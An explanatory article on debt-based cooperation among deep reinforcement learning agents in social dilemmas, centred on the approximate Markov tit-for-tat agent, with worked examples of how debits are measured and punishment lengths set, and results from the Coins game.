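# Debt-based cooperation between deep reinforcement learning agents in social dilemmas

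## Social dilemmas, deep reinforcement learning and the idea of a debt

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network, which lets it work from raw input such as the pixels of a video game. By 2017 the method's best-known successes had come from single-player games, from contests such as Go in which one side's win is the other's loss, and from team games in which all players want the same thing. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, studied social dilemmas, which fall between contests and team games because two agents do well if both hold back, but each does even better by grabbing.

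Debt-based cooperation is one way of handling social dilemmas. An agent keeps a record of what its partner has gained at its expense, or of help given and received, and uses it to decide whether to keep cooperating. People do this all the time, but it is harder for a program that must first learn what counts as harm.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

The smallest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and then collect points. The first number in each cell goes to the row player:

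| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives the row player more points either way, and the same is true for the column player, so two self-interested players get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Game theorists label the payoffs T for temptation (here 5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0), and any game with T > R > P > S has this structure. Mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting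 each other.

Players may behave differently when they meet repeatedly. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, distinguished games with a known last round from games that might always continue. In theory, cooperation fails in the first kind. Neither player fears retaliation after the last round, so both defect in it, which removes the fear of retaliation from the round before, and so on back to the start. In the second kind, future points always matter. The discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much they matter, so that a point one round from now is worth γ points today. Nash also saw that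 γ can instead represent the chance that the game continues for another round.

If players value future rewards enough, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation. The harshest such strategy is grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates how patient players must be for this threat to work with the payoffs in the table. Two grim-trigger players who never slip earn 3/(1 − γ) each. A player who defects gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when γ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here.

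Tit-for-tat is gentler than grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won. Lerer and Peysakhovich attribute its appeal to four properties: it is clear to the partner, nice (it never defects first), provokable and forgiving. But it requires more patience than grim trigger, with a discount factor of at least 2/3, because a partner can alternate between defecting and making up. With γ = 0.6, a partner who defects gains 2 extra points now and loses 3 in the next round, when tit-for-tat retaliates. Those 3 points are worth only 1.8 at the time of the defection, so the partner comes out 0.2 ahead each time. Garrido-Merchán gives the long-run totals as 7.81 for alternating, 7.5 for steady cooperation and 6.5 for steady defection.

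Tit-for-tat can therefore punish too lightly, because it answers one defection with one defection, however much the first was worth. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger also both cope badly with accidents. Under grim trigger, a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good, while two tit-for-tat players will take turns defecting forever, each punishing the other's last punishment.

### Games with a state

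Researchers use Markov games to model games too complex for a four-cell table, such as video games. Game theorists call them stochastic games. A Markov game has a set of states, such as all possible positions on a board, and a set of actions for each player. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, and a reward function gives each player its points. A policy is a rule that maps the current state to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

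Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward a player can expect from state s onward, given both players' policies. The Q-function prices one action at a time:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the resulting state. Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward a player can expect if it takes action a now and then returns to its usual policy. An agent can learn Q from experience by moving its estimate after every step toward the reward it just received plus γ times its best estimate for the next state. Q-functions are useful for tracking debts between agents because Q-values can be subtracted. The Q-value of what a player did, minus the Q-value of what it should have done, measures the size of the misdeed, including its later consequences.

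Training usually happens in self-play, with an agent learning against a copy of itself. In a social dilemma, copies that each maximise their own reward tend to learn to defect, while copies that each receive the sum of both players' rewards learn to cooperate. A naive learner is an agent that pursues only its own reward and treats the other player as part of the environment.

### When defection is a course of conduct

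In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is a single action. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) argues that in real dilemmas, cooperating and defecting describe how somebody behaves over time. It therefore models a dilemma as a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. The payoff table contains the long-run payoffs when these policies play each other: R for two cooperators, P for two defectors, and, when a cooperator meets a defector, S for the cooperator and T for the defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and there is a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

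Researchers still have to decide which policies count as cooperative and which as defecting, and the line is not always obvious. In Gathering, one of two games that Leibo and colleagues built, players earn a point for each apple they collect and can fire a beam that removes a rival from the board for a while after two hits. Hitting a rival earns no points. Naive learners fired more often when apples were scarce, and the researchers used the firing rate to measure defection. Because that rate can take any value, they had to choose cut-offs. Anyone counting wrongs in such a game has the same difficulty deciding how much firing counts as no wrong.

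Much of the work on debts uses a simpler game called Coins. Two players, Red and Blue, move up, down, left or right on a 5×5 grid. When the grid has no coin, a red or blue one appears in a random place with probability 0.1 at each step. A player earns 1 point by moving onto any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In the version Lerer and Peysakhovich used for training, a game lasted 500 steps on average.

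Suppose 100 coins appear, 50 red and 50 blue, and each player gets there first half the time when both chase a coin. If both take only their own colour, each earns 50 points. If both chase everything, each earns 50 points from the coins it collects but loses 2 points for each of the 25 coins stolen from it, and so finishes on 0. If Red chases everything while Blue takes only blue coins, Red collects 50 red coins and 25 blue ones and earns 75, while Blue earns 25, loses 50 and finishes on −25. These payoffs make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose between whole policies rather than single moves.

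In Coins, however, whether a move is part of a defection depends on where the coin lies and what colour it is. The same step to the left can be idle wandering, a step toward one's own coin, or the step that takes the other player's coin. Red may spend four steps walking toward a blue coin before Blue loses anything. Blue also cannot reliably detect defection by comparing Red's moves with those of a cooperative policy, because several routes to a red coin may be equally good and a learned policy will prescribe only one. Lerer and Peysakhovich warned that a grim trigger set off by any departure from the prescribed path would end cooperation over harmless differences or small errors in the network.

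### Why cooperation needs a memory

A more basic obstacle is that the state in Coins records only where the players and the coin are. A blue coin disappears whether Red steals it or Blue picks it up, so a policy that sees only the current board cannot tell an honest partner from a thief, and cannot treat them differently. In some games a misdeed leaves a mark that the victim can see later, but one cannot count on that. Garrido-Merchán notes that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy that ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection, while a single bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation.

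Giving the agent the whole history would work in principle but is nearly useless in practice, because the number of possible histories grows too quickly. Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have more than a million possible histories. In Coins, two players with four moves each produce sixteen combinations at every step. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead proposed adding to the state one or two numbers that summarize how the relationship stands, and a debt is one such number.

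An appendix to the same paper tests whether agents with a little memory learn to cooperate on their own, in one of the settings most favourable to cooperation. The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 1 + w to a player who defects on a cooperator and −s to the cooperator. Each agent sees both moves from the previous round, and the first round starts as if both had just cooperated. The game stops with probability 0.05 after every round, so it lasts 20 rounds on average. The agents learned by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely when good returns follow them. The researchers varied w and set s to 1.5 times w.

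These agents could have played tit-for-tat, grim trigger or Pavlov, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. A stopping probability of 0.05 works like a discount factor of 0.95, so by the formula for grim trigger, the threat of permanent defection outweighs any temptation w up to 19. Yet self-play reached cooperation robustly only when w was below zero, where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does and the game is no longer a dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that people do discover cooperation in laboratory games with similar parameters. Their explanation is that, when there are many possible policies, constant mutual defection often has a larger basin of attraction than the policies that maintain cooperation, so learning ends there from more starting points.

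That result concerns one family of learning rules, and later work has found exceptions. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that agents with the same one-round memory can move from constant defection to Pavlov if they learn a Q-function and start with optimistic enough estimates. As the agents keep defecting, their estimate of defection's value falls towards its true, low level until it drops below their untested estimate for cooperation, so they try cooperating. The proof assumes that both players share one set of estimates and explore very little, though experiments with deep networks showed similar behaviour. In the population model of *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), differences in learning rates alone can determine whether gradient learners end in unconditional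 defection or stable cooperation.

Ordinary learning sometimes finds cooperation, but whether it does can depend on starting values and learning rates that have nothing to do with the dilemma. Theory gives no reason to expect better, because under the folk theorem, a classic result on repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the other could inflict. Learners could therefore settle on many different equilibria. A designer who wants reliable cooperation has a good reason to build in the memory and a rule for using it.

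### Four choices in keeping a debt

A debt-based rule requires four choices. The first is the baseline, the conduct or payoff against which gains and harms are measured. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this can be the cooperative move, but in Coins it has to be something like a learned cooperative policy, including any flaws left by training. The second is how to measure the debt. A stolen coin gives the thief 1 point and takes 2 from the victim, so the debt is 1 or 2 depending on whether the agent counts the gain or the loss. The agent may also count either points already scored or points forecast by a Q-function. The third is what the debt triggers, perhaps a punishment phase of some length once the total passes a threshold, or a change in the agent's reward during training. The fourth is how to clear the debt, whether through punishment, later good conduct or a reset, because the scheme turns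 into grim trigger if the debt can't be cleared.

Tit-for-tat fits the pattern in a minimal way. Its baseline is cooperation, a bad entry in its account triggers defection, and the partner clears the entry by cooperating. The account holds only one bit, so it can't record how large a wrong was or how many there were.

A recent scheme shows the four choices filled in more fully. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that never sees its partner's rewards. To guess at them it swaps seats, asking its own Q-function what the situation would be worth if it were the partner. Adding that guess to its own Q-value gives it a cooperative policy. Subtracting the guess gives a hostile one, harsher than plain selfishness. The baseline is how the agent itself would have acted in the partner's place under the cooperative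 policy. At each step it computes δ, the value it expected from such a partner minus the value of what the partner really did, and updates a total:

G(t) = max{0, G(t − 1) + δ(t)}

When G passes a threshold, the agent resets it to zero and switches to the hostile policy for K steps, during which it does not update G. A partner can reduce its debt by doing better than expected, which makes δ negative, but G cannot fall below zero, so the partner cannot build up credit to offset a later betrayal.

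The agent's switching mattered in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against PPO, a standard policy-gradient learner. A version of the agent that always cooperated earned 0.7 points while the learner earned 3.7. With the account in use, the pair's joint payoff reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. The gain was less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, which earns no reward itself. There two PPO learners scored 14 together, a PPO learner paired with the punishing agent scored 16, and one paired with the agent that never punished scored 18. These differences could be noise, since each pairing had only five runs and the spreads were as large as 5 points, but they give no sign that punishment helped. Morri and colleagues suspect that the harder problem in that game is dividing up the work.

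They call G a CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic, a standard tool for detecting that a process has drifted, rather than a debt. For most of this literature, "debt" is an outsider's description, and the papers' own terms vary. Lerer and Peysakhovich write of a "debit" that their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), adds up from step to step. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, come closest to the everyday language of debt. They describe an "influence balance" that one agent has "owed" to another and can "pay off", and they credit the amTFT debit as their inspiration. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, borrow a term from investing. Their "risk capital" is closer to a budget than to a debt, since it is the amount an agent is willing to lose, and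 it grows as cooperation brings returns. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, use no such term. Their agent cooperates while its own total reward so far is above a threshold, which resembles keeping a debt without recording anything that the partner did.

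## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat: how the debt is measured and punished

Like tit-for-tat, the amTFT agent of Lerer and Peysakhovich starts by cooperating and responds to defection by defecting. It differs by estimating how much reward the partner gained from each move, adding up these gains, and defecting long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained.

### Four policies

Before it plays with a partner, the agent trains in self-play twice, once on the players' summed rewards and once on each player's own. The first run produces a cooperative policy, π^C, for each seat in the game, and the second produces a defecting policy, π^D, for each seat. The agent acts on the two policies for its own seat. It uses the two for the partner's seat to work out what a cooperative partner would have done and how the partner will fare once both sides defect.

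An amTFT agent has to see its partner's actions. It also has to know its partner's rewards, because the debt consists of those rewards. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, built their own version of amTFT and had to assume that each player fully knows the other's rewards, both in training and in play.

### Putting a price on a move

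While it is cooperating, the agent computes a debit after every step:

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C)

Here a is the action the partner took in state s, and a_C is the action that the cooperative policy for the partner's seat would have chosen. Q is the partner's Q-function, computed assuming that both players follow their cooperative policies from the next step onward. D therefore measures how much a single deviation, followed by cooperation, changes the partner's expected return.

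Suppose Red walks four steps across the Coins grid to steal a blue coin. During the first three steps D stays near zero, because the forecast is computed as if Red turns back and cooperates after each one. D may dip slightly below zero if Red is leaving a good spot for catching the next red coin. On the fourth step Red takes the blue coin, collecting a point that a cooperative Red would have left alone, and D jumps to about 1. In a paper written a few months later, the same two researchers, Peysakhovich and Lerer, call amTFT "intention-based" because it judges an action by the consequences expected when it is taken, without waiting to see what happens. The label can mislead, because the agent does not try to guess what the partner is planning and does not treat the walk toward the coin as a defection.

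In theory, the agent can measure the debt one step at a time without losing track of a long scheme. Each debit equals the reward the partner has just received, plus γ times the cooperative value of the next state, minus the cooperative value of the present state. If the agent cooperates throughout and we add up the debits, each discounted back to the start, the values of the in-between states cancel. The sum is then the partner's total reward minus the total it would have earned by cooperating from the start. The small negative debits on the way to the coin belong in that sum because Red lost some reward by making the detour.

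The debit measures the partner's gain and leaves out the agent's loss. This is the right quantity for deterrence, because a punishment has to outweigh the temptation, however large or small the damage. The name "debt" still fits, because every positive debit comes at the agent's expense, provided that the cooperative policies are optimal. These policies maximise the sum of both players' expected rewards, so no other action by the partner can raise that sum. If an action raises the partner's expected total by D, it must lower the agent's by at least D.

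Measuring value also handles equally good routes to a coin. If the learned policy goes right first and the partner goes up first, but both reach the same red coin in the same number of steps, the two Q-values are equal and D is zero. The partner can therefore follow any policy with equivalent outcomes.

With learned policies the guarantee is weaker. If the trained cooperative Red sometimes wanders before picking up its own coin, a more skilful Red will earn more than this baseline and accumulate positive debits even if it never takes a blue coin. The argument about the sum fails because the baseline does not maximise the sum. An agent with a poor model of cooperation can therefore punish a partner for playing well.

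### Paired rollouts

To compute D, the agent needs two Q-values. It could train a network to estimate them, but such estimates proved troublesome. The agent can instead copy the current state of the game and simulate it forward twice, once with the action the partner actually took and once with the cooperative action. From the next step on, both players follow their cooperative policies in both simulations. The agent adds up the partner's rewards in each simulation and takes the difference between the totals. Because the game may involve chance, it repeats the pair of simulations many times and averages the differences.

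Such rollouts follow the definition faithfully but take a lot of computation, because the agent has to run a batch of simulated games for every step of the real one. It also needs a simulator to run them in. Peysakhovich and Lerer list the heavy computation among amTFT's drawbacks, along with its need for very precise estimates of what might have happened.

The length of the rollouts also limits precision. Short rollouts miss delayed consequences, while long ones pick up many rewards unrelated to the move being judged. In Coins, the next coin may be a different color in each copy of the game, and may land next to Red in one but across the board in the other. Each of these chance variations shifts the measured difference by about as much as a theft would. Averaging removes the noise slowly, because halving the typical error takes four times as many simulations.

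Stastny and colleagues found that long rollouts made the debits so variable that the agent detected defections that had not happened. They instead calculated the debit as the difference in immediate reward between the partner's actual action and a simulated cooperative one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this change makes no difference because every round starts from the same state, so the future terms in the two Q-values cancel. It also works tolerably in Coins, where a player who takes the partner's coin gets the point immediately. It would fail in a game like Pong, where a player hits a hard shot and scores many steps later. By the time the point is scored, the partner is acting as a cooperative player would.

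### From the total to a punishment

The agent adds each debit, D, to a running total, W, which starts at zero. It cooperates until W exceeds a threshold T, then switches to its defecting policy for k steps, resets W to zero and returns to cooperation.

The length k is not fixed in advance. Let s′ be the state in which the punishment begins. Write V(s′; cooperate) for the partner's expected total if both players cooperate from there on, and V(s′; k) for its expected total if both defect for k steps and cooperate afterwards. The partner's loss from a punishment of length k is

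L(k) = V(s′; cooperate) − V(s′; k)

and the agent picks the smallest k for which L(k) > αW. The multiplier α sets how far the punishment should exceed the gain. The agent can estimate L(k) with rollouts as well, comparing simulated games that begin with a punishment phase with games that don't. Stastny and colleagues, who had dropped rollouts for the debit, kept them here and made them 20 steps long.

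The paper's main text gives the inequality for k in the wrong direction, but the appendix, where Lerer and Peysakhovich prove their theorem, gives it correctly. An agent built from the main text's version might not punish enough to outweigh the gains from defecting, or might not punish at all.

One example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each player 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1.5, and the cooperator gets −1. The discount factor is 0.9, α is 2, and T is zero, so the agent punishes every gain. A partner who defects once gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so D = W = 0.5 and the partner must lose more than αW = 1 from the punishment.

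During the punishment the partner gets 0 per step where it would have had 1. The first punished step costs it 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81, and so on:

| Length k | Loss counted from the first punished step | The same loss counted from the defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.44 |
| 8 | 5.70 | 5.13 |
| 9 | 6.13 | 5.51 |

One step of punishment would make the partner lose exactly 1, but the loss must exceed 1, so the agent punishes for two steps. The partner gains 0.5 from defecting and loses 1.71 from the punishment, so it would have done better to cooperate.

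The last column is lower than the middle one because the agent can only punish a defection after seeing it. The punishment starts one step later, so the partner discounts its loss by γ when deciding whether to defect. The rule makes L(k) larger than αW, but the partner compares its gain W with γL(k). To be sure that γL(k) exceeds W, the designer must set α to at least 1/γ, which is about 1.11 here. With α = 1.05 and a gain of 0.94, for example, the target is 0.987, so a single step of punishment satisfies the rule. The partner's discounted loss is then only 0.90, which leaves it 0.04 ahead. With α = 1.12, the target rises above 1, so the agent punishes for two steps and the partner no longer gains by defecting.

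Punishments in Coins have to be much longer. When both players chase every coin, each does about half a point worse per coin than if both had collected only their own colour. With α = 2, a theft worth 1 point requires a loss of more than 2 points, which takes more than four coins of mutual defection. A new coin takes ten steps on average to appear, and a player then has to walk to it, so an adequate punishment for one stolen coin lasts more than 40 steps, even without discounting.

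A harsher punishment can be shorter. Stastny and colleagues replaced the selfish policy in the punishment phase with one trained to minimise the partner's reward. Each step then hurts the partner at least as much as a selfish step would, so the agent needs the same number of steps or fewer, but it may give up more of its own reward while it punishes.

### Theorem 1

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that this arrangement makes cooperation the partner's best choice under certain assumptions.

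Approximate Markov tit-for-tat relies on the assumption that cooperative policies are interchangeable, which means that if two pairs of policies both maximise the joint reward, one player's half of the first pair also works with the other player's half of the second. The assumption fails for two people meeting in a corridor, who pass safely if both keep left or both keep right but collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Peysakhovich and Lerer, who make the same assumption for their later agent, point out that without it the players face a coordination problem as well as the temptation to defect.

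They also assume π^D-dominance, which in effect means that the partner can do no better than defect while the agent plays its defecting policy. They assume there is no noise, so the agent has exact values and sees every action correctly. Lastly, they assume that players value the future enough for a long punishment to deter deviation. In every state, the discounted loss from a switch to permanent mutual defection must exceed the most a player could gain from a single deviation.

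In the example, if amTFT punishes a defection by defecting forever, the partner loses 1 point in every later step, a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ) at the time of the partner's defection. This loss exceeds the gain of 0.5 only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.3, the partner loses about 0.43 and still gains overall. The formula for grim trigger gives the same cut-off because grim trigger is amTFT's longest possible punishment.

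Under these assumptions, with every gain punished, a partner that cares only about its own reward does best by cooperating when the amTFT agent cooperates and defecting when it punishes. Since the agent starts by cooperating, the two cooperate throughout and the agent never punishes.

The proof uses a standard result about discounted decision problems. A plan is optimal if the partner can't gain by departing from it once, at any point, and then going back to it.

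Once we fix one player as an amTFT agent, the partner faces an ordinary one-player problem whose state consists of the game state and the number of punishment steps left. While that number is above zero, the amTFT agent defects and the countdown runs at the same speed whatever the partner does. By π^D-dominance, the partner then can't do better than defect.

If the number is zero, the agent is cooperating. Suppose the partner takes some other action, with debit D. If D is zero or negative, it has gained nothing. If D is positive, the partner's total compared with cooperating changes by

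D − γL(k)

because it collects the gain now and the punishment starts in the next step. The agent chose k so that L(k) > αD. The change is therefore less than D(1 − γα), which is zero or negative when α is at least 1/γ. No single departure pays, so no plan beats cooperating.

The theorem concerns a partner facing an agent that is committed to the rule. It does not show that the agent would have an incentive to carry out a punishment when one was due. This may not matter for a program, because the designer can fix the rule in advance.

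The assumption of π^D-dominance is easy to accept in the Prisoner's Dilemma but much harder to accept in a game with lasting consequences. Suppose two players share a fish stock and one starts a ten-step punishment by overfishing. The partner, knowing that cooperation will resume in ten steps, may do better to hold back and keep some fish alive than to join in and deplete the stock. The agent estimated the partner's loss from the punishment by assuming that both would defect. If the partner has a better reply, its actual loss is smaller than the estimate, and k may be too small to deter defection. An appendix to the paper discusses how to relax the assumption. One natural fix is to calculate the partner's loss when it plays its best reply to each punishment, which requires training another policy.

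The absence of noise is the more fragile assumption in practice. Go back to the example with two amTFT agents, A and B, both with T = 0, and suppose that A wrongly detects a defection and punishes for two steps. B sees A defect. Nothing in the debit tells B that this is meant as a punishment, so it records a gain of 0.5 and punishes for two steps in turn:

| Step | A | B | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
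| 1 | defects | cooperates | B records 0.5 |
| 2 | defects | defects | A's punishment ends |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | A records 0.5; B's punishment ends |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | B records 0.5 |

Step 4 repeats step 1, and the cycle continues forever. Each agent earns half a point every three steps, whereas cooperation would have earned it 3 points. Ordinary tit-for-tat is known to have the same weakness, though its punishments are shorter.

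Raising the threshold does not fix this on its own. With T = 1 and α = 2, a false alarm occurs only when W exceeds 1, and the resulting punishment lasts at least three steps. B records 0.5 for each step, reaches 1.5, and passes its own threshold. Lowering α helps more. With T = 1 and α = 1.2, a false alarm that only just passes the threshold leads to two steps of punishment. B's total then reaches 1 but does not exceed it, so cooperation resumes. However, the lower α leaves a smaller margin against real defectors, and B has no tolerance left for the next mistake.

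### αW or αT

The punishment length described so far depends on W, the partner's accumulated debit. This matches Lerer and Peysakhovich's prose, which sets the target at α times the current debit. Their pseudocode is inconsistent, with αW in one line and αT in the next. A programmer who follows it literally will set the length from αT, the multiplier times the threshold.

This apparent one-letter slip can undo the deterrent. Raising the temptation in the example from 1.5 to 4 makes the gain from one defection 3, and lowering the cheated player's payoff to −3 keeps mutual cooperation the best joint outcome. With T = 1, and γ and α still at 0.9 and 2, one defection takes W to 3, well past the threshold.

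With αT the target is 2, and the table above gives three steps of punishment. These reduce the partner's total by about 2.44, less than the 3 it gained by defecting, so it can profit by defecting again as soon as the punishment ends. A partner who defects every fourth step gets a discounted total of about 11.6, against 10 for steady cooperation, while the agent's own total is about −8.7. With αW the target is 6. Eight steps fall just short, so the agent punishes for nine, which reduces the partner's total by 5.51. A partner who defects after each punishment now gets only about 6.1 and would do better to cooperate.

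The reading with αT makes even less sense when T is zero, because the target is then also zero and the agent punishes every defection for one step, however much the partner gained. The proof of Theorem 1 requires a punishment that grows with the gain.

Peysakhovich and Lerer restated the rule more clearly later in 2017, saying that the agent defects for enough periods that the partner's debit "is wiped out". This requires basing the length of the punishment on W. The choice between W and T matters when a partner can take a great deal at once. It has little effect when each gain is small compared with the threshold, because W is then only slightly above T when the punishment begins.

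### What a partner can still take

The agent does not punish its partner until the debt W exceeds the threshold T. If T is above zero, a partner can defect for gains that add up to T, then cooperate for the rest of the game without being punished. The agent may lose more than T, because W measures the partner's gains, not the agent's losses. In Coins, a threshold of 3 lets Red steal about three coins, and Blue loses 6 points as a result.

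Under the assumptions of the theorem, with punishment lengths based on αW and α at least 1/γ, a partner does not benefit from triggering punishment to reset W to zero and regain its allowance. A partner that pushes W over the threshold loses more from the punishment than the whole of W, including the gain it has just made. In return it gets at most a fresh allowance of T, some steps later. It always does at least as well by using up the rest of its current allowance and stopping there. T therefore caps what a partner that maximizes its own return can gain over the whole game. With lengths based on αT there is no such cap, as in the example of the partner that defects every fourth step.

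Debits can be negative, so the update W ← W + D can take the total below zero. A partner with a negative total has credit that offsets later thefts. Morri and colleagues ruled this out in their scheme by holding the total at zero or above. In amTFT, the partner makes no profit by using this credit, because D measures the partner's own gain and it must give up 1 point of expected reward for each point of credit.

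The agent can still lose by it. If Red is slow to collect its own coins, it builds up credit by wasting its own time, which doesn't help Blue. When Red then uses the credit to take a blue coin, Blue loses 2 points and does not react. A selfish partner has no reason to do this, but a clumsy or malicious one might.

When debits are computed from immediate rewards, an agent can gain credit too easily. Suppose Red stands next to a red coin and steps away. The cooperative action would have earned 1 point immediately and Red earned nothing, so the debit is −1. Red then steps back and picks up the coin two steps late. This adds nothing to its total, because the cooperative policy would have made the same moves from there. Red now has a full point of credit for a two-step delay, and can steal a blue coin without being punished. Debits computed from full Q-values would have reflected only the small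 loss from the delay. The case for flooring the total at zero is therefore stronger when debits use immediate rewards.

When the estimates are noisy, a floor makes an innocent partner more likely to be punished. Suppose the errors in D average out to zero but are typically about 0.1 in size. Their sum tends to drift further from zero over time, so after 100 steps W will typically be about 1 away from its true value. Without a floor, an innocent partner in a 500-step game with T = 1 has nearly a two in three chance of being punished at some point. A floor at zero raises that chance because errors in the partner's favour can no longer build up credit to offset later errors against it. Raising T prevents such false alarms but lets real thieves keep more.

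The last difference between amTFT and tit-for-tat is in how they forgive. A tit-for-tat player returns to cooperation only after its partner has cooperated, whereas an amTFT agent returns after its k steps of punishment, whatever its partner did during them. This follows from the theorem, in which the partner does best to defect during a punishment, so its behavior then doesn't indicate what it will do next. But a partner that always defects can exploit the agent again after every punishment, as Lerer and Peysakhovich note in a footnote.

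In the first example, with a temptation of 1.5, such a partner defects on a cooperating agent every third step. It earns a discounted total of about 5.5 when it could have earned 10, so the punishments make these defections unprofitable. The agent's total is about −3.7, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have lost 1 point in the first round and nothing after that. A larger α spaces the losses further apart because each punishment lasts longer, but any finite punishment ends with the agent cooperating again and the account back at zero.

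## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat: what the experiments found

Theorem 1 assumes exact values and optimal policies, but trained networks only approximate them. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore used two games, Coins and a modified version of Pong, to test whether amTFT still sustains cooperation when its policies and debits are estimates.

### Two games and three measures

In ordinary Pong, two players slide paddles up and down the edges of a screen to keep a ball in play, and a player scores when the other misses. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, scoring earns 1 point and conceding loses 2, so every goal lowers the pair's combined score by 1. The best they can do together is to keep the rally going and finish on 0, but a selfish player still wants to score.

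In Coins the agents observe a small grid, but in Pong they learn from screen pixels. Peysakhovich and Lerer, who reused the trained Pong agents later in 2017, report that each frame was shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels and that the network also received the difference between successive frames, to show which way the ball was moving. Training took 38,000 games. The selfish agents learned to try hard for every point, while the agents trained on the summed rewards learned to hit the ball straight back and forth.

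Lerer and Peysakhovich repeated the training 100 times for Coins and 18 times for Pong, because two runs of the same procedure can end in different policies. They then ran a tournament with 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies and scored each strategy on three measures. S₁(X, Y) is the average reward of a player using strategy X against a partner using Y, and S₂(X, Y) is the partner's average reward. C is the cooperative policy and D is the defecting one.

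SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)

Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

SelfMatch is what a strategy earns when it plays against itself. Safety is what it earns against a defector minus what a defector would have earned in its place, so pure defection scores 0 and a strategy that defectors can exploit scores far below 0. IncentC, the incentive to cooperate, is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the strategy than by defecting against it. A negative IncentC means that the strategy rewards defection.

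The incentive measure uses only two kinds of partner, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. A cleverer partner might steal up to the threshold and then stop, and a strategy could score well on this measure while losing to such a partner.

### Coins

In Coins amTFT did most of what the theory promises:

| Strategy | Earns with its own kind | Earns against a defector | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
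| Pure cooperator | 68 | −56 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | −16 |
| Defector | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Two amTFT agents keep about 92 percent of the gain that two pure cooperators make over two defectors. Each agent earns 5 points less than it would in a pair of pure cooperators, probably because of false alarms, since neither is designed to steal unprovoked and every punishment between them is a mistake. A partner earns 65 points by cooperating with amTFT and 32 by defecting, so the incentive to cooperate is 33 points.

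amTFT protects an agent well, but not completely, against a defector. The agent loses 42 fewer points than a pure cooperator would, but does 16 points worse than if it had defected from the start. Any strategy that begins by cooperating loses something to a defector, and amTFT loses more because it resumes cooperating after every punishment.

We can also use these four numbers to work out when a self-interested player would choose amTFT over pure defection. Suppose a fraction p of the player's possible partners use amTFT and the rest defect. The player averages 63p − 14(1 − p) by using amTFT and 32p + 2(1 − p) by defecting, so amTFT is the better choice when p is above 16/47, or about a third. Although amTFT gives its partner a reason to cooperate, a player in a population of defectors therefore has no reason to switch to it alone.

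Later in 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer ran Coins again on a larger, 8-by-8 board, with 10 copies of each policy. Their newer agent, which uses only its own rewards, did about as well there as amTFT. The larger board changes how often players reach coins, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.

### Why grim trigger turned into a defector

Lerer and Peysakhovich also entered a grim trigger agent, which ended up defecting almost all the time.

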